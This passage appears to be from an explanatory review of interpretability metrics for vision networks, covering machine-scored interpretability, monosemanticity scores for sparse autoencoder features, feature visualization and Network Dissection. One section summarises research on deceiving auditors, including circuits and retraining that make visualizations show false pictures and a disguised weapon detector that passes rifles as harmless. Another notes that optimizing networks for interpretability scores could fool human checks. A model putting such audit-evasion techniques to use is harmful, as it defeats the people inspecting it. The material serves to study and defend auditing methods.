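2. For each query, subtract its similarity to the unexciting images from its similarity to the exciting ones: Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋) and Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋).
3. Turn the difference into a probability of answering correctly, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
4. Average p over 20 trials with different images.

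Suppose the exciting query, a terrier, has an average similarity of 0.5 to the exciting images and 0.3 to the unexciting ones, while the other query, a bowl of rice, has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference. The researchers chose it to match human scores on 5% of the units, and they give its value as 0.16. But cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 gives a probability of at most about 0.65. Since the published scores go up to 0.99, the researchers presumably divided by 0.16. In the example, 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so p = 0.87.

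The formula can also give a high probability by elimination. If the terrier were equally similar to both sets, Δ₊ would be 0. A bowl of rice with similarities of 0.1 and 0.4 would then give the same difference of 0.3 and probability of 0.87, although the terrier doesn't especially resemble anything that excites the unit. Colin and colleagues found that people can use elimination too, so it may account for part of the agreement between the score and people.

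The machine and human scores agree closely, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, so for a unit that people would get right 80% of the time in the long run, the measured score is typically off by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimate that no automatic score could have a correlation much above 0.82. The correlation depends heavily on the similarity model, and drops to about 0.5 with LPIPS, the measure behind the Index.

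Averaging over units and comparing whole networks gave a correlation of 0.98, but much of that probably reflects the difference between easy and hard tests. All nine networks scored about 80% on the standard test. The correlation covers 14 experimental conditions because people took several versions of the test, including harder ones, for two of the networks. LPIPS does just as well by this measure, despite doing much worse on individual units.

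A better test is to predict human results before collecting them. The researchers selected the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from those that people hadn't yet judged in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They gave these units to 236 new participants. People did best on the high group, worst on the low group and in between on randomly chosen units, and the correlation across the new units was 0.85. Choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, but the result still shows that researchers can use the score to find units that people will struggle with.

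On this test, the score comes close to replacing human judges for networks like those in the human data, but it has the same faults as the test.

### Seventy million units

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, and the networks differed mostly in their worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units that scored just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

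Networks that were better at naming objects tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.54. The much smaller human experiment had found no clear relation. However, all the averages are within 11 points of each other. If the machine score has baselines as unequal as those that Colin and colleagues found for people, some of the ranking will reflect how easy elimination is in each network. Computing the machine score with uninformative exciting images would settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

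Within networks, wider layers tended to have higher scores, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But deeper layers also tended to score higher, and they are often wider, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

More surprisingly, when the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training, its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first round and then fell as the network got better at naming objects. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

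The network's units scored above chance even before training, when their weights were random. Many responded strongly to colour, so their top-activating images looked alike. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

### Weighting every image by its activation

The Monosemanticity Score (MS) doesn't depend on choosing a fixed number of top images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it to compare SAE features with the original units of networks such as CLIP. A separate network, called the encoder, turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that describes it. The score then uses the cosine similarity sₙₘ between the embeddings of images n and m. It also rescales the feature's activations so that the weakest becomes 0 and the strongest 1. With aₙ as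 the rescaled activation for image n, the score is

MS = (sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ over all pairs)/(sum of aₙaₘ over all pairs).

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 for two dogs, 0.5 for a rug and 0 for a street. The dogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the rug. Each pair's weight is the product of its two activations, so the pair of dogs has a weight of 0.8, the two dog-rug pairs have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and every pair with the street has a weight of 0. The score is the weighted average of the similarities, (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3)/1.7 = 0.58.

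This version of the formula comes from *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026). Pach and colleagues print a version that divides by the number of pairs rather than by the weights. With 96 more photographs of streets in the example, their version would give 0.0002, and no rarely active feature could score well. But their published scores for SAE features go up to 1.00, so they presumably also divided by the weights.

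To validate the score, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people to compare 1,000 pairs of features. Each question showed the 16 top-activating images for each of two features, and participants chose the set that looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose above 90% for the largest differences. The researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences. In the SAEs they used, the average score was about 0.2 and the standard deviation a little under 0.2, so two features picked at random would often score too close together for the score to rank them reliably. The task was also easier than the forced choice, because people only had to judge whether pictures looked alike, not predict anything.

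The original units of CLIP scored about 0.0135, while SAE features from its last layer averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. This gap is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the original units' low scores probably come from the rescaling of activations. The standard deviation among those units was below 0.0005, and it seems unlikely that hundreds of units are all equally hard to interpret. An ordinary unit has positive and negative activations, so a typical image falls near the middle of the rescaled range and gets substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of any two photographs, even if the unit's strongest images all show parrots. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count.

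### How the encoder changes the score

When Pach and colleagues scored the same features with CLIP instead of their usual encoder, DINOv2, the score for the original units rose from 0.0135 to 0.48. The average for one SAE on the last layer rose from 0.19 to 0.61.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's embeddings to point in similar directions, which gives even unrelated images a high cosine similarity. The average similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another network trained on images and text) and 0.52 for CLIP. The Monosemanticity Scores followed the same order. Using each network as its own encoder would therefore tend to give CLIP's features the highest scores, whatever they respond to.

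Treating the score of the original units as a baseline partly corrects for this. With DINOv2, the SAE covers (0.19 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 18%, of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. With CLIP, it covers (0.61 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or 25%. These results are much closer, though they still differ. The problem is also smaller when features are compared using the same encoder. In the user study, scores from DINOv2 and CLIP matched people's choices about equally often.

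### Coherence without an encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. It describes each image by the set of SAE features that are on, meaning above their own average activation in the training data. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|.

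The score of a feature is the average of J over up to 1,000 random pairs of images in which the feature is on. Suppose two photographs of birds both turn on features for wings, beaks and feathers, and the first also turns on sky while the second turns on branches. They share three of five features, so J = 0.6. A third photograph, of an aeroplane, turns on wings, engines and runways. It shares one of six features with the first photograph, so J = 0.17.

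The aeroplane also shows a weakness in the score. A feature for wings in general seems to represent one thing, but its score falls because birds and aeroplanes appear in different surroundings. Conversely, if an SAE has ten nearly identical dog features that always turn on together, each makes the others look more coherent. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that features that turn on together for uninformative reasons could distort the score, and they recommend also checking how varied the images are in the network's own embeddings.

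The new score was compared with the Monosemanticity Score but not with human judgments. For features from DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, where anisotropy is strongest, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

They also tested whether the score predicts the effect of deleting features. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to name 100 kinds of object from the SAE's activations. Then, for each kind of object, they set to zero the N features the classifier weighted most heavily and measured how far its accuracy for that kind fell. If each concept has its own feature, removing a few features should lower accuracy a lot. For each network, the table shows the correlation between an SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy, across 18 SAEs.

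| Network | Features deleted | Coherence score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The coherence score does better than the older score for CLIP, as expected if anisotropy distorts the older one. The older score is slightly better throughout for DINOv3, and it is better for BLIP2 when few features are deleted.

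These correlations could also come from how many features each SAE allows to be active at once, which is 10, 32 or 64 across the 18 SAEs. An SAE with only 10 has to represent each image with fewer features, so deleting one is likely to do more damage. These SAEs also tended to have higher coherence scores. The correlations could therefore appear even if the score predicted nothing among SAEs with the same number of active features. And since the deletion affects only what the added classifier receives, it doesn't show whether the original network depends on those features.

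### Weak activations and hidden similarities

The Index uses only the five strongest images, and the standard version of the machine score takes all its images from the two extremes of a unit's range. When Klindt and colleagues drew both the examples and the queries from closer to the middle of the range, their program became less accurate, as people do. A unit can therefore score high on either measure and still respond to many kinds of things at moderate strength.

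The Monosemanticity Score includes weaker activations, and they can dominate it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 for 10 images and 0.1 for another 1,000. The 10 strong images form 45 pairs, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 45. The 1,000 weak images form 499,500 pairs, each with a weight of 0.01, for a total of 4,995. But the people in the user study saw only the top 16 images, so their answers can't confirm that the score handles the weak ones correctly. Jacquier and colleagues looked at the strongest, middle and weakest images for a few SAE features and found that the images of an ordinary SAE became less coherent as activation fell.

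All these scores also depend on the kinds of similarity their models can measure. A unit might respond to a thin diagonal line near the left edge of the picture. Its top-activating images could show a ladder, a crane and a giraffe's neck, and a model that mainly compares objects and overall appearance would rate them as unrelated, even though someone who noticed the line could predict the unit's responses well. If the images all show dogs on grass, the score is high whether the unit responds to dogs, grass or fur, so it doesn't identify which of these the unit detects.

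Recent evidence suggests that this is a serious problem for SAE features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a score from language research, where such scores usually measure how well a written description of a feature predicts its activity. They validated their version in a user study, but found that the established metrics for vision SAEs correlated neither with it nor with one another. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.80 for the Machine Interpretability Score, which concerns ordinary units and a test based on image similarity. But a score that works for channels may not work for SAE features, and two scores with similar names may measure different things.

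### Training a network to raise its score

Researchers already use automatic scores to make design choices. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses scores for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy to compare training settings, such as the number of rounds and how the training images are varied. Jacquier and colleagues go further and use the Monosemanticity Score to choose a setting. Their SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each image, and they add a penalty that pushes the features just outside this group towards zero. They pick the penalty strength that raises the score most without making the SAE worse at rebuilding the network's activations.

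For a supervised vision transformer with k = 32, this raised the average score from 0.346 to 0.474. The encoder was the network the SAE was meant to explain, so the researchers also ran a check that didn't depend on it. They measured what share of the images activating each feature belonged to the most common class, and found that it rose from 24% to 38%. For CLIP, the score rose less, from 0.498 to 0.526, and the share rose from 22% to 28%. The improvement is therefore probably not just an artifact of the score, although a feature for fur, which appears in many classes, would do badly on the class check even if people found it clear.

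Training millions of weights to raise a score optimizes it far harder than adjusting one setting does, and could exploit any gap between the score and what researchers care about. Many of the network's channels could come to respond to plain colours, which gives similar top images even without training. Or each channel could respond strongly to a few matching photographs while the network computes its output mostly from weaker activations, which the standard machine score ignores. The forced-choice test has the same weakness, so people taking it would be fooled too.

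Researchers cannot train a network directly on the Machine Interpretability Score in its present form, because training needs a version that changes smoothly with the weights. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that someone will find one, but warn that training on it could produce networks that score very well and remain obscure to people. They see a safety risk if users then trust a network because of its high score. The correlation of 0.80 comes from networks that were not trained to raise the score. After such training, researchers would have to test the units on people again, with less extreme images than before.

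## Can images built to excite a unit mislead us?

In the forced-choice experiments, people learned less from feature visualizations than from photographs. There are also reasons to doubt that these synthetic images correctly show what a unit does.

### Following the gradient

To make a feature visualization, the computer starts with random noise and calculates how the unit's response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change form the gradient. It then changes each pixel in proportion to its rate and repeats the process. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

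x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response and η is the step size.

Filter A from the earlier example has weights of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and its gradient is equal to those weights. A patch of four mid-grey pixels, each 0.5, gives a response of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the left pixels to 0.4 and the right ones to 0.6, and the response rises to 0.4. After five steps, the left side is black, the right side is white, and the response is 2, the highest possible for pixels between 0 and 1. The patch now shows the edge that the filter detects.

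In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the process can end at an image that no small change would improve, even if a very different image would excite the unit more. Starting from different noise can therefore produce a different image.

### What the constraints add

With a deep network, this procedure usually produces a fine, noisy pattern that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to people. Such images contain too much high-frequency variation, which is change in brightness from one pixel to the next. To discourage this, researchers often maximize f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty, for example on differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength.

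The penalty can change what a unit seems to detect. Suppose the unit's response is 10 for detailed fur, which has a penalty of 8, and 7 for a smooth brown patch, which has a penalty of 2. Each image's score is the response minus λ times the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the fur scores 8.4 and the patch 6.6. With λ = 1, the fur scores 2 and the patch 5, so the patch scores higher and a researcher might conclude that the unit detects the colour brown.

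Other methods blur the image at each step, or shift, rotate and rescale it slightly so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Some search only among images made by a generative model trained to produce realistic pictures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out that suppressing high frequencies, as blurring does, also removes genuine edges. With a generative model, nobody can tell which details come from the network under study, because the generative model may draw a whole dog for a unit that responds only to ears.

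Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe any such penalty as a hidden assumption about which images are likely in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also argue that the single best image can be unlike any typical one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

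### Fixing the frequencies

Fel and colleagues found that the standard method failed on newer networks. The images it produced for a vision transformer had much more high-frequency content than photographs do. Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and uses the gradient to change only the phases. The researchers chose to vary phase because people recognise objects mainly by it. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step.

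This removes the need for a penalty, but fixing the magnitudes also constrains the image. A plain blue surface has almost no high-frequency content, so MACO cannot produce one, even if the unit responds to it most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, for example to reveal that a network relies on a misleading clue. They also measured a trade-off between realism and activation. For one transformer, removing the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the unit's response from 5.1 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs.

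To test MACO on people, they used the 2021 task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw images from the standard method, MACO images with or without the mask, or no visualizations. The 57 trials covered 19 output units in each of three networks.

MACO helped significantly more than the standard method, which was not significantly better than no visualizations. Compared with no visualizations, MACO without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 79%. With the mask, MACO roughly doubled the odds.

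However, each unit stood for a known class, such as broccoli or Nile crocodiles. A participant who recognised a crocodile in the visualization could choose the copy that showed it more clearly. The study therefore shows that MACO makes classes easier to recognise, but not that it helps people understand a hidden unit whose meaning nobody knows. The study also didn't compare MACO with photographs as explanations.

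### Networks with false pictures

Some researchers have proposed feature visualization as a tool for auditing networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's owner could deceive an auditor who relies on it. They built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added network, E, looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The auditor examines unit A, which the circuit computes as follows:

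B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Let the constant k be 100, and suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 3. Since E is 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so A responds exactly like the feather unit. For a synthetic image with the same F and D, E is 0, so B is 3 and C is 0. A now follows the doughnut unit, so the gradient leads to a picture of a doughnut. The researchers also replaced D with a filter containing the Mona Lisa, and the Mona Lisa appeared in the visualization.

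The trick works because synthetic images look unlike photographs at every step of the process. E distinguished them with 99.49% accuracy. Using the circuit to shuffle the visualizations of all the output units lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the extreme responses that visualization produces. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

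An auditor could discover either trick by noticing the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain the existing weights instead. They change how a unit responds to the noise-like images where the search begins, so that the gradient leads to a picture they chose. A second training objective keeps the unit's responses to photographs almost the same. In one ResNet-50, the visualization of the unit for wolf spiders took on the eyes and spotted fur of a Dalmatian, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

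They also built a weapon detector that wrongly classified assault rifles as harmless, then disguised the feature responsible. The feature's visualization showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. They repeated the visualization from 100 random starts and got similar results each time, so agreement between runs doesn't rule out manipulation.

### Checking against photographs

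Bareeva and colleagues propose a simple defence, comparing the visualization with the photographs that activate the feature most. None of the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature showed a penguin, so the mismatch with the visualization would alert an auditor. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the manipulation. But the photograph that activated the unit most now showed a Dalmatian, so an auditor who looked only at that one would have wrongly taken it as confirmation of the visualization.

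This defence can fail if someone manipulates the photographs' ranking too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained all the channels in a layer to respond strongly to two chosen photographs and to slightly altered copies of them. This changed both the synthetic images and the top-activating photographs. Most channels ended up with the same ones, which would look suspicious to anyone who examined several channels. In one layer, though, the channels' overall ranking of photographs changed relatively little, so an auditor who looked at photographs from the whole range of responses, not just the top, would have had a better chance of finding out what the channels do.

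### Different paths in ordinary networks

Most networks have not been manipulated in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

For ten classes, they correlated each layer's activations for the visualizations with its activations for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the correlation so that 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the usual similarity between photographs of the same class. For example, if photographs correlate at 0.1 across classes and 0.3 within a class, a correlation of 0.15 between visualizations and photographs scores (0.15 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.25.

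The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. To check whether any unfamiliar image would produce this result, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. The network still processed photographs of the same class in these collections much more similarly than it processed visualizations and photographs, except in the last few layers.

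The evidence from Geirhos and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. They compared activations separately at every position in the image, so a visualization with cat faces scattered across it could score low because it activated the right channels in the wrong places. Photographs of one class also tend to share backgrounds, which a visualization is supposed to leave out. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also tested only the output units of one network, with one visualization method. It gives good reason not to treat a visualization as a record of how the network recognises a cat, but the image might still correctly show what the final unit responds to.

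### Making the images more natural

Two newer methods try to keep the images closer to photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, no longer maximize the unit's response. They adjust the image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs. When they made images for the output units of a ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO. (Fel and colleagues had found that six other networks correctly classified between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a similar network, so the result may depend heavily on the settings.)

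In a study with 58 people, VITAL also received better ratings than the other methods. For hidden units, however, participants rated how well each image matched the patches of photographs that most activate the unit. VITAL uses such patches as references, so some resemblance is built in. For the same reason, VITAL would probably do well on the test of Geirhos and colleagues, and it can't provide an independent check on the photographs.

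Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to draw many images instead of searching for a single best one. They aim to draw each image x with probability proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is how likely the image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much activation matters. With β = 1, if two images have the same p(x) and one activates the feature by 1 more, the method should draw that image about 2.7 times as often as the other.

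Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, for 100 features of a DINOv3 network. Zhou and colleagues' new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92, though the two methods' images activated the features to a similar degree. But the raters didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to anything, and a generator trained on photographs may produce recognisable objects even when the feature responds to something else. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

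### What the proof rules out

Better visualization methods can't remove every limit. Geirhos and colleagues considered a perfect visualization, which gives the exact images with the highest and lowest responses, together with those two responses. They asked how well someone could use it to predict the unit's response to any other image. Guessing the midpoint of the two responses is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. They proved that if nothing else is known about the unit, no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error.

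A one-pixel image shows how these images can mislead us. Suppose two units both give their lowest response, 0, to a black pixel (0) and their highest, 1, to a white pixel (1). The first unit's response stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second's rises to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both units can have the same visualization, but for a pixel of 0.5 the first responds with 0 and the second with 1. Any prediction of that response from that visualization alone must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

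The result still holds when the function is known to be a neural network, to consist of linear pieces, or to only rise or only fall. Even for convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. A straight-line function of a single input is simple enough to recover completely. A strict limit on how fast the response can change may also help to tell whether the response is closer to its highest or lowest value.

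These are worst-case results. They require a good prediction for every possible image, including meaningless noise, and they assume that the person has only the visualization. The proof covers trained networks, but it allows any training data, including data designed to produce a misleading unit, so it doesn't show how often misleading units appear in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

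The proof is also compatible with the 2020 experiment, in which people succeeded with synthetic images. The way people read these images may work for many ordinary units, but they can't tell from the image alone whether it works for the unit they are looking at. Top-activating photographs have the same limitation, because a unit's strong responses to a few images don't determine how it responds to others.

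If simpler functions are easier to recover, people should find units with simpler responses easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this among 84 units of InceptionV1. Units were easier for people to predict when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimization, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker when they included all the steps, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relation.

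### Using a visualization as evidence

A visualization shows that one image strongly excites the unit, which anyone can confirm by feeding the image back into the network. This can be enough to refute a claim. For example, if an image of fur with no dog in it strongly excites a supposed dog detector, the unit doesn't respond only to dogs. But a visualization doesn't show which photographs excite the unit, or how the unit responds to weaker examples.

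Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs from a dataset. Researchers should also vary the starting noise, the constraints and the number of steps, because details that change with these choices may come from the procedure rather than the unit. Geirhos and colleagues used between 6 and 512 steps for the images in one of their figures, depending on what looked best, and note that there is no principled way to choose.

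Researchers should then turn the picture into a prediction and test it on new photographs. If the visualization of channel 17 shows shaggy brown texture, they can measure the channel's response to shaggy dogs, short-haired dogs, bears and rugs. They should include photographs that excite the channel only moderately. When auditing someone else's network, they should choose the photographs themselves so that the owner can't prepare the network's responses to them.

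## Does a unit match the label it is given?

Checking whether channel 17 matches the label "dog" requires images in which someone has already marked the dogs. With enough marked images, a program can compare every unit in a network with hundreds of possible labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Later methods generate a description instead of choosing from a fixed list, which allows more detailed labels but makes them harder to check.

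### Comparing a unit with a mask

Bau and colleagues combined several labelled image collections into one called Broden. It covers more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For most concepts, a mask marks the exact pixels where the concept appears, while labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image. Network Dissection then tests how well each convolutional unit picks out the pixels of each concept:

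1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in values between the original ones, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and inside the mask, and the pixels that are active, inside the mask or both. Add up each count over all the images and divide the first total by the second. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
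5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels in total, the masks for "dog" cover 4,000 pixels, and 300 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/4,700 = 0.064. The unit therefore counts as a dog detector unless another concept scores higher. But 70% of its active pixels lie outside the dog masks, and it misses 92.5% of the pixels inside them.

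The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. If the 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels and dogs cover 2% of them. If the active pixels were scattered at random, about 20 of them would land on a dog, for an IoU of 0.004. So a unit that passes the cut-off has some association with the concept, but it may be a poor detector.

The cut-off is also harder to pass for some concepts than for others. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% of them can't score above 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. By the same reasoning, a unit can pass only for concepts that cover roughly 0.02% to 12.5% of the pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

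### Detectors in the networks of 2017

Bau and colleagues applied the method to the standard networks of the time and counted the concepts that had at least one detector. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the first layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, and detectors for objects and parts were more common in the last convolutional layer. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help identify it. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors.

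ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Machine Interpretability Scores later suggested almost the opposite, with GoogLeNet ahead of every other network. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first counts concepts and the second averages over units. Counting also favours wide layers. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more detectors appeared, although the network was no more accurate. The ResNet layer in their comparison has more than 2,000 units, so some of its lead may come from its width. Bau and colleagues also used the count to compare single units with randomly rotated directions.

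Network Dissection checked its labels by showing people 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. The participants judged whether the label described most of the regions. Among units that people had been able to interpret, participants accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse in the first layer partly because Broden, the dataset that supplies them, has few words for simple patterns.

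A fixed vocabulary causes problems in later layers too. If Broden has no label for what a unit responds to, the unit gets either no label or the nearest available one. For example, people said one unit detected windows, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". The threshold also limits the test because it discards all but the strongest 0.5% of activations. A unit could respond strongly to dogs and a little less strongly to bears, and the bears would not affect its score. The people who checked the labels also saw only the strongest responses, so they couldn't have noticed the bears.

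### The butterfly unit

Before Network Dissection, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that some hidden units detect objects in a network trained only to classify scenes. They looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same kind of object.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, objected that 60 images are too few. They recorded the responses of AlexNet's units to all 721,536 training photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit seemed to be an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 photographs showed them. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so 95% of them were outside the top 60. The unit didn't respond at all to 72 of the Monarchs.

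A lower threshold would include more Monarchs, but also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the share of Monarchs above it and the share of other photographs above it. For this unit the gap was 82 percentage points, which sounds impressive. Yet they report that more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something else. (Their other figures imply slightly less than 99%.)

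Most of this discrepancy arises because only one in 581 photographs shows a Monarch. Suppose the unit is active for 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other photographs, a gap of 82 points. It is then active for about 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other photographs, so about 99% of the photographs that activate it show something else. If half of the collection showed Monarchs and the threshold stayed the same, that figure would be about 11%. The 99% therefore depends on the collection, which here has a thousand classes, and could be very different in another.

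Rarity can't explain all of the results, though. Gale and colleagues also measured what percentage of a class's photographs excited a unit more than every photograph from other classes. The highest for any unit was 8%, again for Monarchs. A single odd photograph can greatly lower this percentage, but the results were similarly poor when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% of the photographs that activated the unit to come from other classes.

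They then examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. None reached the 75% standard on ImageNet, and at least one had no photographs from the tested bus class among its top 60. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a few of the apparent errors may be street scenes with buses in the background. Still, a label that fits a unit on Broden doesn't necessarily fit it on another collection of images.

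Labels based on synthetic images were no more reliable. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of people saw a common object for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. When people agreed on a name for a hidden unit, the name matched the class of the photograph that most activated the unit in only 34% of cases for the convolutional layer and 23% for the layer after it. The 34% figure is based on only about 11 units.

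Gale and colleagues acknowledge that "object detector" has no fixed meaning. They suggest that a reasonable standard would require a threshold at which the unit is active for most images in the class and most images that activate it belong to the class. They conclude that the units they tested are not object detectors, but that some respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others.

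### Precision and recall

One number can't describe how well a label fits a unit. If we use the label to predict when the unit will be active, precision is the share of images matching the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating images that match the label. With the butterfly unit's threshold set at the top 60 photographs, "Monarch butterfly" has a recall of 98% but a precision of 5%. Nearly all the photographs that activate the unit show monarchs, but most photographs of monarchs fall below the threshold.

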